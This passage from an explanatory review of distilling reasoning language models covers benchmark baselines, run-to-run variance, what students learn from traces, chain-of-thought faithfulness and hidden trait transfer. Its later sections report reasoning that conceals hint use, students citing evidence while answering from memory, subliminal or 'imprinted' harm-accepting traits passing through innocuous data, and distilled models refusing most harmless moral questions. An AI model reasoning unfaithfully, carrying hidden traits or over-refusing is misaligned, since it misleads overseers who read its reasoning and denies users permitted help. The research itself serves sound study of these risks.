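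GPT-4o is also the wrong reference for measuring what distillation added. Guo and colleagues state that the students surpassed the original instruction-tuned models, but their comparison with GPT-4o leaves out those models' scores. The omission hardly matters for the maths tests, where the gains were very large. Guha and colleagues found that the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solved 15.0% of AIME 2024. The missing score would be more informative for GPQA, where a 7-billion-parameter student roughly equalled GPT-4o.

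In the same work, Guo and colleagues tested whether the student needed a teacher. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, programming and science problems for over 10,000 steps, using only reinforcement learning. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, well below the distilled model of the same size on all three. Their early attempts to train 7- and 16-billion-parameter models the same way brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. For a developer with a small model, training on traces from a strong teacher was therefore cheaper and more effective than reinforcement learning alone.

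#### Before and after, with the same model

Microsoft's reports on its own Phi models include the baseline. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for one small model before and after fine-tuning on a teacher's traces, and after a further stage that trained it to prefer its better answers:

| Stage | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini | 10.0 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
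| After distillation | 43.3 | 89.3 | 48.3 |
| After the preference stage | 50.0 | 90.4 | 49.0 |

Most of the gain came from distillation. The gain was 33 points on AIME, where the model started at 10%, and 17 on MATH, where it already solved most problems. These results can be reconciled with those of Kajitsuka and colleagues, whose student models got worse mostly on maths they had already learned to do, and better on tasks where the teacher was far ahead.

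The larger Phi-4-reasoning has 14 billion parameters and learned from OpenAI's o3-mini. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes its data as continuing the approach behind Orca, and Arindam Mitra, the first author of the Orca 2 paper, is one of its authors. The team fine-tuned Phi-4 on more than 1.4 million questions with long reasoning traces and answers, choosing questions at the edge of what Phi-4 could solve. When a question had no reliable answer key, they estimated its difficulty by how often a weaker model's answers matched a stronger model's usual answer.

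Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a variant with a short stage of reinforcement learning, both scored more than 50 points higher than Phi-4 on AIME 2025 and more than 25 points higher on LiveCodeBench. Both also improved by 30 to 60 points on planning meetings, finding short routes and solving logical constraints, none of which the training had targeted. Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 22 points on a test of following instructions. These gains are broader than those Gudibande and colleagues had found. They were smaller in biology and chemistry than in maths and physics, though, which fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that fine-tuning adds little knowledge.

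The training data contained 8.3 billion tokens, about 55 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues had used. The kind of text had also changed, and the starting models were much better. The later results are therefore consistent with the earlier finding that up to 150 million tokens of ordinary ChatGPT conversation didn't improve a weak model's accuracy, but they overturn the general advice to give up on distillation.

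### OpenThinker3 and the model it beat

OpenThinker3-7B, which Guha and colleagues released in June 2025, shows how well a small student model could perform after training on a public dataset. They used eight tests to choose among recipes and held back four others until the recipe was final. The table compares OpenThinker3 on those four with its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and with DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. HMMT is a maths competition for secondary-school students, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions from subject specialists.

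| Test | Starting model (%) | DeepSeek's distilled 7B (%) | OpenThinker3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 2.0 | 25.0 | 42.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | 16.3 | 34.5 | 51.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.7 | 12.4 | 10.2 |

Training on a million reasoning traces in maths, programming and science raised the starting model's score by 45 points on AIME 2025 but did not improve it on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions depend on specialised knowledge.

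The 15-point lead over DeepSeek's student on AIME 2025 is harder to interpret. DeepSeek started from a Qwen model specialised in maths and used 800,000 examples from its own teacher model, whereas Guha and colleagues used 1.2 million traces from QwQ-32B. The starting model alone can make a large difference. When Guha and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Qwen model of similar size on the same 100,000 traces, the Llama model reached 30.3% on AIME 2025 and the Qwen model 41.0%.

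Their best evidence for the dataset is a less famous comparison. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on two other large public datasets, with 1 million and 1.4 million examples. Across all 12 tests, these students averaged 47.3% and 42.1%, while OpenThinker3 averaged 55.3%. Data volume can't explain this lead, since one of the other datasets was larger than OpenThinker3's. The project's previous version also supports this conclusion. It scored 38.7% on AIME 2025 with about 1 million examples, and the new recipe added 14.6 points with only a fifth more data.

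OpenThinker3 also averaged slightly higher across 12 tests than Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B, with a small lead of two points. Nemotron-Nano-8B was trained on 3.9 million examples, with some reinforcement learning, and averaged 53.2%.

In their 2026 experiments on agents, Kopiczko and colleagues also measured the students before training. With the strongest teacher, both students gained more than 40 points on AppWorld.

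### How far scores move without any training

Some published gains are small enough to disappear when the test is run again. A model that samples its tokens at random gives different answers from run to run, and AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, ran DeepSeek's distilled models dozens of times under identical settings. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores on AIME 2024 ranged from 20.0% (6 problems) to 43.3% (13 problems). When they repeated the whole procedure, no average over 64 runs moved by more than 1.4 points.

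Zhu and colleagues give a rule for how many runs are enough:

$$N \ge \left(\frac{z\,s}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of single-run scores, $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error, and $z$ depends on the confidence level (about 1.64 for 90%). For DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student on AIME 2025, an error of one point requires 94 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 5.9 points. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, 28 runs are enough.

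The same figure can be used to estimate the error in a typical published comparison, which averages five runs per model. If the two models are equally good, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, so a gap of 6 points or more will appear by chance about one time in ten. Abdin and colleagues found that for every model they tested, including OpenAI's and DeepSeek's, two five-run averages on AIME could differ by 5 to 10 points, so they used 50 to 64 runs for AIME 2025.

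OpenThinker3's lead of 15.3 points is solid by this standard. Guha and colleagues ran AIME ten times per model, so the difference between two averages has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, and the lead is nearly six times that.

Other published leads are less certain. *DeepDistill* (2025) reports a 32-billion-parameter student that scored 75.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for DeepSeek's student of the same size. That 3.2-point lead is less than one AIME problem is worth. The 7-point lead on LiveCodeBench, 64.2% against 57.2%, is more convincing.

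#### The same model in three laboratories

Differences in the test set-up can matter more than chance. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model has at least three scores on GPQA Diamond:

| Who ran the test | GPQA Diamond (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 49.1 | 55.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 54.7 | 54.4 |
| Guha and colleagues | 33.2 | 51.3 |

The AIME scores agree reasonably well. The GPQA scores span more than 21 points, although the model and the questions are the same. Part of this spread comes from the position of the correct option. Zhu and colleagues put it first in every question, as some evaluation software does by default, and found that moving it elsewhere usually lowered models' scores by more than five points. It is less clear why the third score is so low, but the prompt and the way a program extracts the chosen letter are possible causes.

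OpenThinker3 scored 53.7% on GPQA Diamond, which Guha and colleagues report as a lead of 20.5 points over DeepSeek's student. The lead over DeepSeek's own published score is 4.6 points. Both figures are correct, but only the first comes from testing both models with the same software. Even then, a setup that suits one model's answer format better can produce a lead.

Zhu and colleagues found that other details had smaller effects. Using different versions of the AIME problems, which treat diagrams differently, changed scores by up to 3.9 points. Putting the instruction before the question instead of after it, or splitting the model over two processors, changed them by less than two points. The system message can matter more. Orca 2's developers found that theirs changed the score on DROP by 13 points.

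### A checklist for a fair comparison

These cases suggest five checks before anyone credits a distillation method with a gain.

1. **Use the same starting model.** Otherwise the comparison also measures which starting model was better.
2. **Report the pre-distillation baseline.** Test the student before training, with the prompt and answer format that suit it, so that learning a new format doesn't count as learning to reason.
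3. **Keep some tests unseen.** A test that guided any choice during development is no longer a neutral judge. Abdin and colleagues used AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond to choose their training recipe, and kept the version of Phi-4-reasoning-plus that did best on AIME 2024. Their result on AIME 2025, which appeared after the training data was final, is therefore the more trustworthy one.
4. **Check for contamination.** The training questions must not contain the test questions, including reworded versions.
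5. **Repeat the runs, and rerun the competitors too.** Zhu and colleagues advise against copying a competitor's published score, and ask for a confidence interval instead of the best result.

DeepSeek's student models show why the third and fourth checks matter. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 54.4% on AIME 2024 and 40.0% on AIME 2025, and the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 71.8% to 56.6%. DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 79.8% to about 75%. The 2025 problems may have been harder for weaker models, but the students may also have been trained on some of the 2024 problems or close variants of them.

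Guha and colleagues also tested their contamination check. They mixed 3,000 original questions with 3,092 taken from the tests, either copied directly or disguised with synonyms, new variable names and different formatting. The software missed 12 of the test questions and wrongly discarded 1.4% of the original ones. It checks only the fine-tuning data, so it can't detect whether Qwen had seen a test question earlier. AIME 2025 avoids this problem because it was held after Qwen2.5 came out in 2024.

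Applied to the two students, the checks give this result:

| Check | Orca | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting model | Yes against Vicuna-13B, no against ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Yes against two other datasets, no against DeepSeek's student |
| Pre-distillation baseline | The main comparison was with Vicuna, not the original LLaMA | Yes, and the gain was 45 points on AIME 2025 |
| Unseen tests | The questions in both main tests were public before Orca's training | Four tests kept back until the end |
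| Contamination | A serious risk, because FLAN-v2 consists of public datasets | Two methods, tried first on disguised copies |
| Repeated runs | Less important, because both main tests have thousands of questions | Ten for AIME, three for GPQA Diamond, one for MATH |
| Judge | GPT-4, also the teacher, for open-ended questions | Programs that check answers and run code |

OpenThinker3's gain over its own starting model passes every check. Its lead over DeepSeek's student model is real on the maths and programming tests but isn't due to the dataset alone. Orca's lead over Vicuna on tests with fixed answers is too large to be chance, but its cause remains unclear.

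The open reconstructions of Orca's data would allow a cleaner experiment. A developer could take questions that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered in OpenOrca and train three copies of the same LLaMA model: one on FLAN-v2's original short answers, one on GPT-3.5's explanations and one on GPT-4's. Comparing the first two copies would show the effect of explanations, and comparing the last two would show the effect of a stronger teacher. Repeating the experiment with a tenth of the questions would measure the effect of data volume.

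## What the student learns from the traces

A higher test score doesn't show what a student learned from its teacher. The student may have learned a way of reasoning that it can apply to unfamiliar problems, such as splitting a problem into parts and checking the result. Or it may have learned only the style of reasoning (its length, layout and words such as "wait") and still solve problems much as it did before. The imitation models that Gudibande and colleagues built clearly learned only the style, since they wrote like ChatGPT without becoming more accurate. The evidence is more mixed for students of reasoning models, whose accuracy often did rise.

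### Structure against content

One way to find out which parts of a trace matter is to damage them and train on the result. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, did this with 4,618 correct maths traces from an early version of QwQ-32B. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged version and averaged its scores on four maths tests:

| Training traces | Average score (%) |
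|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 56.7 |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3 |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of the digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| Two-thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written-up solution | 49.5 |
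| All steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Errors inside the steps, even ones such as 1 + 1 = 3, did little harm unless every digit was random. Putting the steps out of order removed the whole gain.

The students trained on disordered traces still sounded like reasoning models. After training on shuffled steps, the student began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before it had anything to reconsider. Students trained on steps from other problems wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1". When two-thirds of the steps were missing from the training traces, the student used words like "Wait" 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but its average score fell to 53.5%.

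The differences of two or three points between the kinds of wrong content are too small to rank them, because a quarter of the average comes from AIME's 30 problems. The drop of nine points or more from shuffling is more convincing. The student had 32 billion parameters and could already do arithmetic, so it could probably ignore the false sums. Smaller students may depend more on correct content. Ho and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter student did better with correctly reasoned traces than with the same number of randomly chosen ones.

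Not every experiment found that the order of the reasoning matters. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which students still improved when trained on shuffled reasoning, on reasoning placed after the answer, or on only a few key tokens of the reasoning. Short traces may help mainly by supplying useful terms, whereas each step of a long trace depends on the ones before it.

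### Correct traces and correct answers

If a student can learn to reach right answers from wrong steps, correct steps in its output may not explain its right answers either. Testing this requires traces that a program can check step by step, which is rarely possible in competition maths. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) therefore used questions whose answers appear in an accompanying text.

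The researchers used rules to build a two-step trace for each question. The first step names the type of question, and the second quotes the relevant fact. For example, one text lists the jobs of Morus Hasratyan, and the question is where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University. He was there from 1965 to 1966 and at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975, so the answer is the museum, and the question type is one event during another. For a second training set, the researchers put a wrong type and a wrong fact in the traces but kept the right final answers.

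They fine-tuned two small students on each set and on answers alone. The tests were CoTemp QA, with questions like the one about Hasratyan, MARCO, with real search queries, and bAbI, with simple reading puzzles. These were the percentages of correct final answers:

| Test | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
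| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Each kind of training did best on one of the tests. Overall, Bhambri and colleagues found that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems. On bAbI, students trained on correct traces produced a wrong trace but a right answer on 71.5% of the questions, and got both right on only 22.6%.

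However, two of these tests, CoTemp QA and bAbI, hardly need a trace. On both, students trained on correct traces wrote only about 45 tokens of reasoning and did worse than students trained on answers alone. A student that can find the answer in the text has little need to rely on its own two steps. Students trained on wrong facts also still quoted the right fact for 57% and 74% of the CoTemp QA questions, which raises a question about the marking. Bhambri and colleagues limit their conclusions to questions of this kind.

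One hundred people also rated four kinds of trace, 25 for each kind. When asked whether the reasoning helped them understand why the model answered as it did, they gave DeepSeek-R1's traces 3.31 out of 5 and the rule-built traces 4.86. They also found DeepSeek-R1's traces much more tiring to read. Yet for three of the four students compared, training on DeepSeek-R1's traces gave the highest accuracy and training on the rule-built traces gave the lowest. The traces that train a student best may therefore be poor explanations for people.

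### Following the teacher on new problems

A student that had learned the teacher's way of reasoning should follow it on problems it never saw in training. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, looked for this in three open students, including DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. They collected the students' answers to AIME and GPQA questions and gave every sentence to three models: the teacher, the student and the student as it was before distillation. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, each model's probability is

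$$p = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\Big)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gave to token $k$. If the teacher's value was much higher than the original student's, the sentence counted as coming from the teacher. If those two agreed but the distilled student's value was different, usually higher, Liu and colleagues counted the sentence as one that distillation had boosted.

Together, these two kinds made up more than 70% of the sentences on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the model analyses the question and plans. LIMO-v2, a student trained on a small, carefully chosen set, had more early teacher sentences in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. In the smaller DeepSeek students, boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers, so distillation also strengthens patterns that don't help. Liu and colleagues then chose training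 examples rich in teacher sentences, and the students trained on them improved.

This is the best evidence that the teacher's influence carries over to new problems. But the method can't distinguish a useful plan from a verbal habit, because it counts both as teacher sentences.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of thought on problems that take people longer, with an average correlation of 0.64. For six models distilled from it, the correlation averaged 0.34, down from 0.53 before distillation. These students also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as they had before. Hu and colleagues conclude that the students copied the length of the teacher's reasoning without learning which problems need long reasoning.

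Human response times are an indirect standard, though, and average accuracy on these puzzles rose from 85.7% to 90.0%. The student that Li, Cao and colleagues trained did lengthen its answers more on harder problems. Its average answer grew from 684 tokens to 3,972 on MATH problems, about six times as long, and from 825 to 15,902 on the harder AIME problems, about 19 times as long.

### Inside the students

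In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) examined students' weights because outputs alone can't show what training changed inside a student. They trained only LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights, on three students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Each adapter stored its changes to a layer in 16 directions, which made it possible to compare adapters from different training runs.

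For teachers, they blended a reasoning model with an ordinary one, as Lan and colleagues had, in six proportions. Past a certain proportion, the blend stopped writing long reasoning. Adapters trained on blends from before that point shared five to eight of their 16 directions, and adapters from after it had mostly lost them. Kim and colleagues removed the shared directions with

$$\Delta W' = (I - VV^{\top})\,\Delta W$$

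where $\Delta W$ is the change that training made to a layer's weights, the columns of $V$ are the shared directions and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. The product $VV^{\top}\Delta W$ is the part of the change that lies along the shared directions, so the formula subtracts that part and keeps the rest. These are the averages on 200 MATH problems over all combinations of teacher and student:

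| Student | Words such as "wait" per 1,000 words | Tokens per answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9 |
| Trained on long traces | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9 |
| Trained on long traces, shared directions removed | 0.6 | 1,075 | 24.7 |
| Trained on short answers | 1.6 | 1,218 | 24.3 |

Removing the directions stopped the long, hesitant style and restored most of the lost accuracy. Adding them worked less well. When Kim and colleagues added the directions, at twice their original strength, to a student of the short-answer teacher, the student began hesitating but rarely finished an answer.

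These students learned to produce text that looked like reasoning, but became less accurate. This may be true only of very small models trained on about 1,000 to 2,300 problems, and full fine-tuning may store the change differently. For some combinations, removing random parts of the change worked nearly as well as removing the shared directions, so those directions may simply hold most of what training added.

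A second test examined attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the one a model is processing. Some of a reasoning model's attention units repeatedly attend to a few sentences in a trace, often ones that state a plan or express doubt about a result. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student attends to the same sentences. The researchers ran a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student on 128 of the teacher's traces, and ranked the sentences by the attention each model gave them.

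With distillation, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.70 to 0.78 on MATH traces and from 0.67 to 0.71 on MMLU traces. The overlap between the models' top five sentences also rose by roughly half a sentence on each test. Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's key sentences. But the change is small, and most of the agreement existed before training, perhaps because any capable model would rank the same sentences highly. The researchers' next step supports the conclusion more strongly, since deleting such sentences from the traces made students learn less.

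### Whether the reasoning can be trusted

Whether a student model learns a way of reasoning or only the look of one matters for oversight, because people read a model's written reasoning to check on the model. A doctor may look for the step that led to a diagnosis, and a company may search an agent's chain of thought for signs that it plans to cheat. These checks work only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that the written steps reflect what produced the answer. Confirming that every step is correct does not show that a chain is faithful, and a faithful chain can contain mistakes.

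Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, with and without hints that pointed to an answer. Some hints gave a user's opinion, and others appeared in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier work with the same kinds of hint had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Training method predicted a model's rate better than size did.

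A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would miss most of them. These percentages depend on the marking method. In separate work, Young found that three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart on the same cases.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without artificially planted hints, such as a model justifying the same answer to two logically contradictory questions. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether each written step is needed for the answer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, the figure was under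 18%.

#### Tests on distilled students

Young's list doesn't describe any of the 12 models as distilled, and direct tests on students are harder to find. The closest is an experiment on whether students use the evidence they are given. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student questions about scientific papers, then changed one fact in each paper so that it supported a different answer and asked again. They call sticking to the original answer "evidence bypass" and measured it on the questions each student had first answered correctly.

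| Training | Correct, original paper (%) | Correct, changed paper (%) | Kept the original answer (%) | Claims the paper supports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 69.8 |
| Answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning traces with correct answers | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 64.2 |
| Student's own text, scored by the teacher | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |

Each kind of training that raised accuracy on the original papers also made the student less responsive to changes in them, which an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown. In the last row, bypass rose by about 5 points on questions where the untrained student had the weakest preference for an answer and by about 20 where it had the strongest, so the student seems to have relied more on the answers it preferred before training.

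Changing the training method can reduce the problem. When the teacher, but not the student, saw the exact passage that settled each question, the student's accuracy rose to 60.6% on the original papers and 52.6% on the changed ones, and bypass fell to 14.8%. Training on pairs of papers that supported different answers also recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on changed papers. These tests measure the student's behaviour, not its internal reasoning, but citing a paper while answering from memory misleads the reader.

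Other tests found that the written steps can get worse as the answers improve. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* audited a medical model's steps before and after distillation, and found that its hedging words didn't reflect the change in the steps' reliability. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models including one fine-tuned on two million DeepSeek-R1 traces. The models hesitated and corrected themselves more after training, but lower confidence, as measured by their own probabilities, didn't explain the increase. In a separate comparison, a distilled student sounded more decisive than its teacher. A student's "wait" or "I'm not sure" is therefore not a reliable sign of doubt.

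### What else passes from teacher to student

Developers usually distil a model to copy a skill, but a teacher's answers also reflect its habits. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones and found that safety behaviour worsened in some ways and improved in others. The distilled models gave stereotyped answers to 10.5% of harmless prompts, against 4.9% for the ordinary models, and refused 32.0% of harmless moral questions, against 0.5%. But they leaked private information less often, at a rate of 49.7% against 96.5% in one test that tried to extract it.

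A trait can also pass to the student through text unrelated to it, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give the teacher a system message saying, for example, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything besides numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest, without the system message. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

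The effect depends heavily on conditions:

- **Adapter size.** The number of directions in a LoRA adapter is its rank. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and both weakened at lower and higher ranks. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared.
- **System message.** A student trained and tested with Qwen's default message chose "wolf" in up to 50.4% of answers, compared with 8.9% before training. With an empty message in the test, it never did so in more than 13.1%.
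- **Model.** Nief and colleagues found the effect in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1, and a preference for dolphins didn't pass at all. Cloud and colleagues also found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Transfer was most reliable when teacher and student started from the same model.
- **Amount of data.** In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the measured trace of the teacher's trait roughly quadrupled as the training set grew from 10,000 to 60,000 examples.

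Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as fragile. The hidden signal is concentrated in a few tokens. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), five tokens per sequence carried about 70% of the difference between text from a biased teacher and text from a neutral one.

#### Traits in ordinary answers

An effect similar to the one seen with random numbers also appeared with correct answers to science questions, which are more realistic training data. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one that leaned towards accepting a risk of harm to people in order to reach a goal and one that leaned towards avoiding it. Both versions and the original then answered thousands of ordinary reasoning questions, and they kept only the questions that all three could solve. The training data contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

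They fine-tuned students with different base models on these answers and tested them on scenarios in which a business goal conflicts with people's safety. These were the percentages of scenarios in which the student avoided the harm:

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

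The students also got better at the science questions, so a developer who checked only their accuracy would have missed the effect. It was weaker with a Mistral teacher, and Granite hardly responded to it. The teacher's tendency had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests.

Tang and Yen tried several ways to close the gap between the two students. At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have chosen different tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "held". Leaving these tokens out of the loss cut the gap from 27.7 points to 19.6 for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the gap. Later training to prefer safer answers made both students more cautious, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher was still behind the student of the original one.

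Text filters can't find a tendency like this, and deleting refusals, as Hartford did, would remove nothing. The gap also appeared when the teachers only scored what the students wrote, so training on the student's own text doesn't prevent the transfer either. *Distill to Detect* (2026) found that such scoring instils a hidden bias with far fewer examples than training on fixed teacher outputs does.

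Tang and Yen also trained adapters, so their results don't show whether the tendency would pass to students under full fine-tuning, which removed the effect in Nief and colleagues' experiments. Replacing the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's did make the students more cautious, with no significant loss of accuracy.
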